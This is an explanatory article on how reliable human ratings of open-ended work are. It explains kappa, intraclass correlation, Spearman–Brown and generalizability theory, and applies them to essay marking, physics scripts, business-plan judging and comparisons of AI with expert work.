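# How reliable human judgments of open-ended AI work are

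## What it means for a rating to be reliable

Many professional tasks, such as writing a memo, a plan or a slide deck, have no single correct answer, so claims that an AI system does them at an expert level rest mostly on ratings from people who read its work. These raters often disagree. Researchers in education and psychology have measured this kind of disagreement for more than a century, using the term reliability. Reliability is the degree to which a rating would stay the same if another competent person, or the same person on another day, judged the same work.

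Reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of any single score. Suppose three experts independently score one strategy memo 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. It is hard to say what a client learns about the memo from the average of 6. The expert who gave the 4 may mark everything harshly, may usually be generous but have found a flaw the others missed, may dislike memos that open with the recommendation, or may have been tired. We can't tell which from the three scores. If the same experts score fifty memos, the explanations become easier to tell apart, because a harsh marker gives low scores across the board, while an expert with different tastes ranks the memos in a different order.

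### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of works to which two raters give the same verdict. OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare AI work with human work, reports this figure for its raters. Percent agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters each fail five of the same 100 memos at random and pass the rest, they will still agree on about 90.

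Measures of chance-corrected agreement subtract the agreement that raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates. The best known, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, worked through hypothetical sets of 100 verdicts to see how far kappa and percent agreement can part. Here are three of their sets, with "pass" and "fail" as the verdicts:

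| Both pass | Only rater A passes | Only rater B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | .70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | .32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −.05 |

When raters agree on 85% of the memos, kappa is .70 if they pass about half the memos and .32 if they pass nearly all of them. In the bottom row, the raters agree on 90 memos but never fail the same memo, and kappa is just below zero.

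Statisticians dispute whether such a result reflects badly on the raters or on kappa. Two raters who pass 95% of memos may do so because they correctly see that nearly all the memos are good. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa doesn't account for this expertise, because it estimates chance agreement only from how often each verdict occurs. Kappa also assumes that raters guess, which is a poor model of how people judge. Other formulas make different assumptions about chance. One of them, Gwet's AC1, gives .89 for the bottom row, where kappa gives −.05. Because the results can differ this much, it seems wiser to look at percent agreement, kappa and the frequency of each verdict together than to trust any one of them.

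Kappa can be low even when ratings usually match. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −.11 because one rating accounted for the great majority of cases. In the same study, kappa was .91 for a count whose values were well spread.

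When raters score on a scale, a 7 against an 8 is a smaller disagreement than a 2 against an 8. Weighted kappa accounts for this by weighting each disagreement by how far apart the scores are. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes alpha as the default for messy data from many raters. The chapter also notes that kappa with quadratic weights estimates another statistic, the intraclass correlation.

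### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual measure for numerical scores. It rests on variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean:

ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + error variance)

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) describes the intraclass correlation (ICC) as the proportion of variance that comes from the object of measurement, and shows that it equals the correlation between independent raters' scores for the same works. An ICC of .40 for one rater, called the single-rater reliability, means that 40% of the variance in that rater's scores reflects differences between the works. By a common rule of thumb, which is only a convention, values below .40 are poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and .75 or more excellent.

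US intelligence analysis offers a close real counterpart to the three experts and their memo. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) had 15 raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The raters held or were studying for research degrees and had experience of marking essays. They scored with a detailed rubric based on the intelligence community's standards, after two hours of training in which they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply it. Single-rater reliability was still only .366.

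An ICC can count or ignore the difference between a harsh rater and a lenient one. Suppose one expert gives three memos 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 6, 8 and 10. Both experts rank and space the memos identically, so an ICC for consistency is 1. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the four-point gap as error. The variance among the memos is 4 and the variance between the two experts' averages is 8, so the coefficient is 4 / (4 + 8), or .33. Consistency is enough when the same people rate every work and only the ranking matters, but absolute agreement matters when different people rate different works or a score has to reach a fixed cutoff.

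A report that gives an ICC without saying which form it used can therefore mislead readers. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers compared three systems. The ICC for the consistency of their averaged scores was .888, which is excellent by the rule of thumb. But their absolute agreement was low to moderate, below the alpha of .667 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum for tentative conclusions.

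### Averaging several raters

The word "averaged" matters as much as the word "consistency". When raters err independently, their errors partly cancel: with n raters, the error variance of the average falls to one nth of its former size, while the variance between works stays where it was. Putting this into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, in which R₁ is the single-rater reliability and Rₙ the reliability of the average of n raters:

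Rₙ = n × R₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × R₁)

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is mainly concerned with splitting the error in AI evaluations into its sources, but includes a neat human example. Nine coders read 50 responses to prompts about state institutions and judged which country each response favoured. Agreement between individual coders was modest, with an alpha of .38. The average of all nine had a reliability of .85. Alpha is not quite the same statistic as a single-rater ICC, but treating it as one reproduces the result:

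R₉ = 9 × .38 / (1 + 8 × .38) = 3.42 / 4.04 = .85

Both figures are correct. The .38 is the reliability of a single coder's ratings. The .85 is roughly the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of nine other coders from the same pool. Each added coder improves reliability less as the panel grows. The formula gives .55 for two coders, .65 for three and .75 for five.

Reliability rises in much the same way for the intelligence reports, from .366 for one rater to .608 for three and .897 for all fifteen, and Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three. They also found that raters applied one criterion, on the use of visual information, much less reliably than the rest. Leaving it out raised the three-rater figure to .759, about as much as doubling the panel to six would have. A small panel does not help much when individual raters barely agree. In *How well do large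 language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, a study of AI answers about recovery from back surgery, the ICC for relevance was .154 for one rater and only .353 for the average of three.

### Rater noise, shared bias and validity

Averaging reduces rater noise, the differences between ratings of the same work that come from who rated it and when. It does not reduce shared bias, which is an error that most raters make in the same direction, such as favouring longer text. Suppose rater noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and a shared liking for fluent prose adds 1 point to a memo's score. The expected squared error is then 4 + 1 = 5 for one rater's score and 1 + 1 = 2 for the average of four raters. For the average of a hundred it is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 1.

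Agreement statistics do not reveal an error that all the raters share, and such an error can even raise them. Suppose the quality of a set of memos has a variance of 1, the raters' noise has a variance of 2, and there is no bias. Single-rater reliability is then 1 / 3, or .33. Now suppose all the raters have the same taste for length, length is unrelated to quality, and this taste adds a variance of 1 to the scores. Reliability rises to (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2), or .50. A large panel of these raters would produce very repeatable scores, but half the variance in those scores would come from length.

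A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable score can still be invalid, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Validity requires reliability, however, because scores that fluctuate at random cannot measure anything. Marcoci and colleagues therefore treat reliability as something to establish before asking whether a rubric captures good reasoning, or whether reports that score well on it make accurate predictions. More ratings of the same kind will not reveal a bias that raters share, but an investigator can look for one by swapping the order in which two answers appear, planting known errors, or checking scores against later outcomes.

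### Restricted range

Because the ICC is a ratio, it also depends on how much the works differ in quality. Suppose a client collects memos from beginners and veterans, and their quality has a variance of 4 on a ten-point scale. Rater noise also has a variance of 4, so single-rater reliability is 4 / (4 + 4), or .50. The client then throws out the weak memos, and the variance in quality among the rest is only 0.5. The same raters, whose typical error is still 2 points, now have a reliability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4), or .11. Statisticians call this range restriction. The low kappa of raters who pass 95% of memos has a similar cause, since there is little variation among the works for the raters to agree about.

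Erosheva and colleagues showed the effect in real scores for 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Across all applications, reliability was .34 for one reviewer and .61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimate for one reviewer dropped to zero once fewer than about 70% of the total remained. An earlier study of 25 funded proposals had also found zero reliability, which other writers took as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, standard estimation methods can also return exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

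Comparisons of good AI work with good professional work probably cover a narrow range of quality. A low reliability coefficient in such a comparison is not by itself evidence that the raters were careless, but whatever the reason for it, it means that one rater's scores can hardly be used to tell the works apart.

### Generalizability theory

The ICC combines all variation other than the differences between works into a single error term. That may be enough for judging particular memos. But a claim that an analyst or an AI system writes expert-level memos is about the producer, whose score depends on which memos it had to write and who read them. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in a 1972 book, splits the error into its sources.

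In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores describe. This is traditionally a student, so its symbol is p for "person", but it can also be an AI system. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the task (t) or the rater (r). A person's universe score is their average over all the tasks and raters that the investigator would accept as fair substitutes for the ones in the study.

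In a crossed design, every rater scores every person's work on every task. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example of each. In one clinical skills examination, the same two raters scored every student at all five stations, which is a crossed design. In a study of the TOEFL, a test of English, all examinees wrote on the same tasks, but different raters scored each examinee's answer to each task, which is a nested design. Nesting makes a large study practical but provides less information. If a low score comes from a rater who scored nothing else, nobody can tell whether the rater was harsh or the essay was weak.

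For the fully crossed design, written p × t × r, the variance of single scores is the sum of seven variance components:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(r) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(tr) + σ²(ptr)

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) uses a voluntary science assessment in California in 1989–1990 as an example. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations, on tasks such as working out which materials conduct electricity, devising a way to classify leaves, and testing lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student's written answers to every task on a scale from 0 to 4. The table below gives the components from an analysis of variance, and what remains of each after averaging under each of two possible designs.

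| Component | What it captures | One task, one rater | Five tasks, three raters | Ten tasks, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, σ²(p) | Real differences between students | .298 | .298 | .298 |
| Task, σ²(t) | Some tasks are harder than others | .092 | .018 | .009 |
| Rater, σ²(r) | Some raters are harsher than others | .003 | .001 | .003 |
| Person-by-task, σ²(pt) | Students do well on different tasks | .493 | .099 | .049 |
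| Person-by-rater, σ²(pr) | Raters rank the students differently | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Task-by-rater, σ²(tr) | Raters rank the tasks' difficulty differently | .002 | .000 | .000 |
| Residual, σ²(ptr) | The three-way interaction and all unexplained error | .148 | .010 | .015 |

The components for single scores add up to 1.036. Person-by-task variation makes up 48% of that total: a student who did well with the rocks might do badly with the leaves. General differences between students make up 29%, and the three components for raters' harshness and rankings together make up less than 1%.

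How much of this counts as error depends on the decision. If the aim is to rank people who all did the same tasks for the same raters, a hard task or a harsh rater affects everyone alike, and only the terms that combine p with something else do damage. Their sum is the relative error variance. With nₜ tasks and nᵣ raters it is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(ptr)/(nₜ × nᵣ)

If the aim is to say whether someone meets a fixed standard, the difficulty of the tasks and the harshness of the raters matter too, which gives the absolute error variance:

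σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(tr)/(nₜ × nᵣ)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is for rankings, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, is for absolute levels:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

With five tasks and three raters, the relative error variance is .493/5 + 0/3 + .148/15 = .108, so the generalizability coefficient is .298 / (.298 + .108), or .73. Adding the task and rater terms raises the error variance to .128, which is the absolute error variance, and gives a dependability coefficient of .70. The standard error of a student's average on the four-point scale is the square root of .128, or .36. With ten tasks and one rater, the relative and absolute error variances fall to .064 and .077, and the coefficients rise to .82 and .80. This second design is more precise even though it needs ten ratings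 per student instead of fifteen.

This kind of calculation, which uses known variance components to project the precision of another design, is called a decision study. In the California data, one task and one rater would give a generalizability coefficient of .32, and no number of raters could raise the coefficient for one task above .298 / (.298 + .493), or .38. Decision studies can also compare kinds of rater. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the coefficient for two tasks and two raters was .81 with humans and .71 with AI.

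Brennan therefore warns about the figure that studies most often report, the correlation between two raters who score the same task. When everyone does only one task, skill at that task can't be distinguished from general ability, so the person-by-task component is counted as real differences between people. For the California data, the correlation would be about (.298 + .493) / (.298 + .493 + .148), or .84, while the figure for how well the same single score represents a student's ability across tasks is only .32. Similarly, two experts may agree closely about one memo without learning much about the analyst's next one.

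An investigator can treat the tasks as fixed, meaning that these particular tasks are the only ones of interest. The coefficient then rises even though the data haven't changed. In NCME's worked example, a writing assessment with three prompts and two raters, it rises from .74 to .88. The higher figure is legitimate, but it supports claims about only those three prompts.

Raters can matter much more than they did in the California data, where they had training and a well-defined rubric and all the students did the same tasks. Brennan notes that studies from 1912 and 1913 found a wide spread of marks for the same school essays, and that agreement tends to be lower when people choose their own tasks or produce unique work, as in portfolios. Strategy memos are closer to that kind of work, and the single-rater figure for intelligence reports was .366 even with training and a rubric. If the person-by-task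 and person-by-rater components in the California data were swapped, ten tasks with one rater would give a coefficient of only .37, compared with .63 for five tasks with three raters, and the advice to add tasks rather than raters would be badly wrong.

To find out which situation applies, a study needs at least two conditions of each facet. NCME's slides call having only one "the problem of one". If only one rater scores each work, researchers cannot separate that rater's taste from the quality of the work, and any coefficient that leaves the rater out will be biased. The same problem arises when a study covers only one occasion. Brennan observes that few studies collect work or ratings more than once, although those that repeated science tasks found that students' rankings on a single task changed considerably from one occasion to the next.

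## Essays marked by several readers

### Readers without a common standard

Researchers have studied disagreement over open-ended work longest in essay marking. In an influential study from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961). The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They used a nine-point scale with no agreed standard, because the researchers wanted to see how readers' opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

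Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between pairs of readers was .31.

The wide spread of grades partly reflects the number of readers, since a group of 53 will include some outliers even if most of them agree. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 2 points and single-rater reliability is .75, which is excellent by the usual rule of thumb. Each reader's error then has a standard deviation of 1 point, and 53 readers would still typically give a paper five or six different grades. The actual spread was much wider than that, but the correlation is a better measure of how far the readers agreed.

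If we treat the .31 correlation as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .47 for the average of two readers and .69 for five. It takes nine readers to reach .80. The students varied widely in ability, so a narrow range of quality can't explain the low correlation.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers, but in the rest Diederich and colleagues found substantial agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought". They identified the schools by factor analysis, a method they used to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor", roughly the personality that comes through in the writing. An earlier ETS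 study by Torgerson and Green (1950), *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had also found considerable agreement and three weak schools of thought. It had only 20 readers and 38 essays, and Torgerson and Green warned that their schools might be due to chance.

If most members of a panel belong to the same school of thought, they share a bias that adding more readers like them will not remove. Recruiting from several professions may not help either. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the business executives, for example, do not seem to have had a standard of their own. The English teachers may just have graded with less noise, which would raise their correlations with everyone.

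### What training and rubrics change

Diederich later turned the findings into a scoring guide with eight criteria, each worth up to five points. Raters weighted the scores and added them up. Researchers used this "Diederich scale" for more than two decades. Critics have objected that the 1961 study and the rubrics derived from it reduce writing to a few standard qualities. Haswell, once one of those critics, replies that Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to score papers mechanically.

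The criticism affects how to interpret any reliability figure from trained raters. Raters can agree because they have learned to recognize quality, or because they have all agreed to ignore something. If a rubric left out flavor, raters who care about it would stop disagreeing with the others, and reliability would rise without any gain in validity.

Agreement can be much higher when raters are trained and use a rubric. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analyzed 419 texts by Norwegian elementary school pupils, who wrote, for instance, about what they would do as prime minister. Two raters scored each text on eight five-level scales: audience awareness, organization, content relevance, vocabulary, sentence construction, spelling, legibility and punctuation. The raters came from a pool of university staff and graduate students whom Skar had trained through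 supervised rating and discussion.

Differences between pupils accounted for 51.3% of the total variance. The difference in harshness between the two raters accounted for 0.0%, and differences in how they ranked the pupils accounted for 3.0%. The scales mattered more than the raters. Different pupils did well on different scales, which accounted for 14.4% of the variance, and some scales drew higher scores than others, which accounted for 13.5%. With two raters and eight scales, the dependability coefficient was .89, or .95 if these eight scales are the only ones of interest.

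The published variance components imply a single-rater reliability of between .56 and .83 on any one scale. It would take three to eleven of the 1961 readers to match that. However, two raters are too few to show how much trained raters generally differ in harshness, and another pair might have differed more.

Each Norwegian pupil's score was the average of two ratings, so the second rating directly reduced noise. British examinations instead use second ratings for routine monitoring, as Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*. Different pairs of raters overlap on different samples of candidates, so the design is neither crossed nor nested, and Bimpeh and colleagues propose estimating the variance components one question at a time. This monitoring can catch an erratic rater, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the score of a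 script that only one person has read.

The training need not be long. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on whether AI-written interpretations help people to read poems closely. The 400 participants picked out features of three poems, such as a distinctive word or a line that reveals the poet's perspective, and explained the effect of each in two or three sentences. Two graders with English degrees, one of them a PhD student, used two-hour training sessions to agree on how to apply the rubric, then both scored the answers of 70 participants. The single-rater ICC for the quality of interpretation and writing was .76. The graders also agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a participant had identified a feature correctly, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they gave each verdict.

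Two hours of training does not guarantee such a result. Raters of the intelligence reports had the same amount, and their single-rater reliability was only .366. The poetry answers were much shorter and responded to narrow questions. They probably also varied more in quality, because some participants had AI help and others had none. Seeing a single AI interpretation raised the average interpretation score by almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and graders agree more easily when the differences between answers are larger.

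None of these studies compared trained and untrained raters on the same texts, so the size of the training effect is uncertain. The gap between .31 and figures around .75 also reflects different writers, tasks and rubrics. Training and rubrics probably still account for much of the gap, since they directly address the differences in standards that the 1961 readers showed.

### Whether the task matters more than the rater

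The Norwegian data contain only one text per pupil, so the 51.3% combines general writing skill with how well the task suited each pupil. A study of automated essay scoring, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), could separate the two because it had two texts from each writer.

Song, Lee and Jiao had four texts per writer. For *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, they took writing tasks from AP Chinese, an American exam through which high school students can earn college credit. Thirty college students of Mandarin told two stories, each based on four pictures, and answered two emails, with 15 minutes for each task. Two experienced AP raters and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, using the official rubric. The variance components for the overall scores were:

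| Component | Stories, human raters | Emails, human raters | Stories, AI raters | Emails, AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | .286 | .504 | .345 | .345 |
| Task | .090 | .103 | .037 | .000 |
| Rater | .091 | .096 | .036 | .000 |
| Writer-by-task | .093 | .297 | .130 | .433 |
| Writer-by-rater | .059 | .054 | .094 | .021 |
| Task-by-rater | .000 | .004 | .070 | .188 |
| Residual | .068 | .088 | .311 | .396 |

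For the human raters, the writer-by-task component is modestly larger than the writer-by-rater component for stories (.093 against .059) and much larger for emails (.297 against .054). The same pattern holds for the separate scores the raters gave for task completion, delivery and language use. The choice of task therefore matters more than the choice of trained rater when ranking writers.

The answer is less clear when a writer has to meet a fixed standard, because absolute error then matters. For stories, the task and writer-by-task components add up to .183, and the corresponding rater components add up to .150. For emails, the sums are .400 and .150.

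Tasks and raters can partly substitute for each other. Song, Lee and Jiao estimate that with one human rater, a student would have to write four stories and four emails for the generalizability coefficient to reach .80. With two raters, two of each would be enough. Both designs need eight ratings per student, but with two raters the student writes four pieces instead of eight.

As with the California science tasks, agreement between raters on a single text does not show how much a writer's scores vary from task to task. The expected correlation between two human raters scoring the same text was .75 for stories and .85 for emails. When Song, Lee and Jiao treated the task as a sample from many possible tasks, the coefficient for one text and one rater fell to .57 for stories and .54 for emails. Although raters agreed more closely on emails, one rater's score on an email was no better than a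 score on a story as evidence of how the writer would do on another task.

The AI raters were less reliable than the human ones. Their coefficients for one text and one rater were .39 for stories and .29 for emails. They differed less from one another in overall harshness than the humans did, but more in how they ranked the students. The large residuals mean that their rankings also shifted from task to task. Mixed panels gave more reliable scores than AI-only panels. One human and two AI raters, for example, were more reliable than three AI raters. For emails, however, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI made the scores less reliable, because the AI scores then had two thirds of the weight.

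These results provide little evidence about current AI. The seven models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models have replaced all of them. The AI components also describe disagreement between seven models, whereas an exam board might use only one. The human components are imprecise because they are based on only two raters and 30 students.

Studies of AI scoring usually take human scores as the benchmark, so noise in the human scores can make an AI rater look worse than it is. This may be one reason human–AI agreement varies so widely across the research reviewed in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). The review cites .70 as the preferred weighted kappa between automated and human scores, but whether an AI can reach that depends partly on how reliable the human scores are. If an AI perfectly reproduced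 the consensus of the 1961 readers, its scores would still correlate with a typical reader's at only about .56, the square root of .31.

### Ten physics scripts and a narrow range

The scoring of a physics exam problem provides a small but unusually clear example of restricted range. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four instructors score ten handwritten answers to a problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. The instructors had first developed the rubric together and practised on other answers. They scored each answer on six skills from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 18 points.

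The ICC was .88 for all ten scripts. For the seven that were clearly good or clearly bad it was .92, and for the three middling ones it was .28. Tang and colleagues describe these figures as reliabilities of the instructors' average, but the scores they publish reproduce them as single-rater reliabilities. Here are the scores for the middling scripts:

| Script | Instructor 1 | Instructor 2 | Instructor 3 | Instructor 4 | Average |
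|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 4 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Student 6 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13.5 |
| Student 10 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14.25 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of awarding partial credit. That is part of the explanation, but the narrow range of quality among the middling scripts seems to matter much more. Instructors' scores for the same script did not vary much more for the middling scripts than for the others, with standard deviations of about 2.1 and 1.7 points. But the scripts' average scores spanned less than 3 points for the middling scripts and more than 13 for the others.

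The published scores make it possible to separate the two effects. If the instructors had disagreed about the middling scripts only as much as they did about the others, the ICC would have risen from .28 to about .37. If the middling scripts had instead varied in quality as much as the other seven did, the ICC would have been about .89, even with no improvement in the instructors' marking.

With only ten scripts, the exact values deserve little weight. One of the forty recorded scores is a 20, which is above the rubric's maximum. Sorting the scripts by their scores also contributes to the contrast, because it puts the widest differences in one group and the narrowest in the other.

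A better rubric may still help. The instructors scored ten other scripts with a checklist that awarded points for specific steps in each part of the problem. The ICC was .94 overall and .89 for middling scripts, and the typical disagreement over a script fell from about 1.8 points out of 18 to 1.4 out of 20. Some of that improvement may come from the new scripts, because three of them earned full marks from everyone, compared with one in the earlier set. A checklist is also easier to write for a physics problem, whose correct steps the instructors know in advance, than for a strategy memo.

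As AI work approaches expert quality, comparing the two becomes more like marking the three middling scripts than marking the full set of ten. A high ICC from a study that included a lot of weak work is therefore weak evidence that the same raters can tell which is better, a good AI memo or a good human one.

Having each rater compare two works removes one source of disagreement, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. Instructor 4 gave every middling script its lowest score, and the ICC for these scripts rises from .28 to .54 when it measures only consistency between raters. Close comparisons remain difficult, though. All four instructors scored student 10 above student 4, and these students' averages are 2.75 points apart. The averages of students 10 and 6 are only 0.75 points apart, and two instructors favoured student 10, one favoured student 6, and one gave them the same score.

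## Strategy memos and business plans judged by experts

Essay marks can usually be checked only against other readers' marks, but expert ratings of business plans can also be checked against whether the businesses later grow, struggle or close. Most studies test either whether experts agree on which plan is better or whether the plans they favour turn out better, but not both. Few report how far individual judges agreed.

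### How far investors agree about a plan

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) studied whether AI can write and evaluate business strategies, and an endnote to their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, gives one of the few agreement figures. They obtained 731 plans from ten cycles of a business school's start-up competition and kept the 138 that described the business fully in text. The judges were 137 venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies). Three to five of them had scored each plan on ten criteria, such as the team, the finances and the market.

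The ICC between individual investors was .25, which is poor by the usual rule of thumb and lower than the .366 for raters of intelligence reports. Different investors scored different plans, so part of the disagreement may be due to some investors scoring more harshly than others. The plans were first-round entries, so a narrow range of quality is probably not the main reason for the low ICC.

The table shows what a single-rater reliability of .25 implies if scores are roughly normally distributed. The last column gives the chance that a panel would rank two randomly chosen plans in the same order as the average score from all such investors. Random guessing would match that order 50% of the time.

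| Investors per plan | Reliability of their average | Chance of matching the overall order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 67% |
| 4 | .57 | 77% |
| 12 | .80 | 85% |

Two investors working separately would agree about which of two plans is better only 58% of the time.

Some of this disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people. *Aggregate vs Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares an AI system that scores business ideas using past scores from a mixture of evaluators with one that uses a single evaluator's past scores. The second version came closer to that evaluator's own scores. One evaluator's past scores would not have helped if evaluators differed only through random error. A panel's average therefore depends partly on its members' individual standards.

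### Whether high-scoring plans do better

The largest test of judges' scores against later outcomes comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for entrepreneurs aged 40 or younger. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone analyze 2,506 firms that submitted plans in its first year. The plans averaged 13,000 words plus financial spreadsheets. Twenty judges with business experience and knowledge of local conditions scored them without seeing the applicants' names. The judges practised on sample plans and typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each real one. Their marks on ten criteria added up to a maximum of 100.

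To check the scoring, the organizers had a team from a British business school rescore 204 of the plans. The team's average was within 0.4 points of the original judges' average. But similar averages don't show that the two groups agreed about individual plans, because they could have ranked the plans in opposite orders and still had the same average.

Three years after the competition, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with whether each firm was operating and with its employment, sales and profits. They analyzed winners and non-winners separately because winners received grants averaging almost $50,000. Among non-winners, higher scores went with slightly worse results on all four measures, but no association was statistically significant. Among winners, scores were weakly associated with employment, but this association was no longer significant after controlling for grant size. Scores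 were not significantly associated with winners' survival, sales or profits.

The judges' scores varied widely, from 2 to 73 for non-winners and from 30 to 91 for winners. The firms' results did too. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile had five times as many employees as one at the 10th.

Marks for the owner's "ability to manage" did better than the total score. Among non-winners, they predicted all four outcomes, even after a correction for testing many criteria at once, but among winners they predicted none. The judges' mark for a plan's overall promise, which should have captured anything the other criteria missed, had no significant positive association with success in either group.

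Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) found a more favourable result in *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* They studied 652 ventures that joined a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 2005 and 2012. The service sent a short, standardized summary of each venture to its active mentors, who were experienced entrepreneurs and executives. On average, 144 mentors received each summary and about six offered to work with the venture. The mentors responded independently, and the entrepreneurs never learned how many mentors had offered.

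This secrecy matters because a high rating can cause success by attracting money or encouraging the founders. McKenzie and Sansone cite a competition in Ghana where judges' scores did help predict growth, but Scott and colleagues point out that the entrepreneurs there knew their scores.

About 22.4% of the MIT ventures eventually reached commercialization, meaning they regularly sold the product or service they had set out to provide. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach it, after adjustment for characteristics such as industry and patents. The relationship was strong for hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but weak and not statistically significant for consumer products, consumer web services and business software. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020),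 reports the same difference between industries in a sample of 537 ventures.

Mentors' interest is an imperfect measure of perceived quality, since they could volunteer because a technology appealed to them personally. Commercialization is also a modest standard of success, as a venture may reach it and still lose money.

### What a larger panel could add

A single expert's rating is noisy, but the MIT results support the argument that the average of many ratings still carries information. Scott and colleagues also suggest that the mentors' predictive power comes from combining a large and varied group. Much of that power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, who greatly outnumbered the specialists.

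Mentor interest predicts commercialization only weakly, however. With 22.4% of ventures reaching commercialization, a difference of 3.8 percentage points per standard deviation is equivalent to a correlation of about .09. A venture one standard deviation above average in mentor interest would have a 26% chance of commercialization, and one a standard deviation below average would have a 19% chance. An investor who backs hundreds of ventures could profit from that difference, but it is of very little help in predicting which of two particular ventures will do better. These figures average over all industries, so the relationship in hardware or medicine was presumably stronger.

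Scott and colleagues do not report how well individual mentors agreed with each other, but a hypothetical example shows why pooling their judgments matters. If a single mentor's reliability were only .05, the average of 144 mentors would still have a reliability of .88. Noise lowers a score's correlation with other measures, so the observed correlation is the noise-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. One mentor's choices would then correlate with commercialization at about .02, too weak to detect in a sample of 652.

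The same formula can test whether noise explains the Nigerian result. Each plan seems to have had one judge, and if those judges were as noisy as the start-up competition's investors, their reliability was .25. The square root of .25 is .5, so the average score of an unlimited number of such judges would have correlated with success twice as strongly as one judge's score did. McKenzie and Sansone had outcomes for more than 1,050 non-winners. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of zero or slightly less is hard to reconcile with a true correlation above about .06 for single judges, or .12 for the averaged scores. A much larger panel might therefore have found a weak relationship that the actual judges missed, but probably not a strong one.

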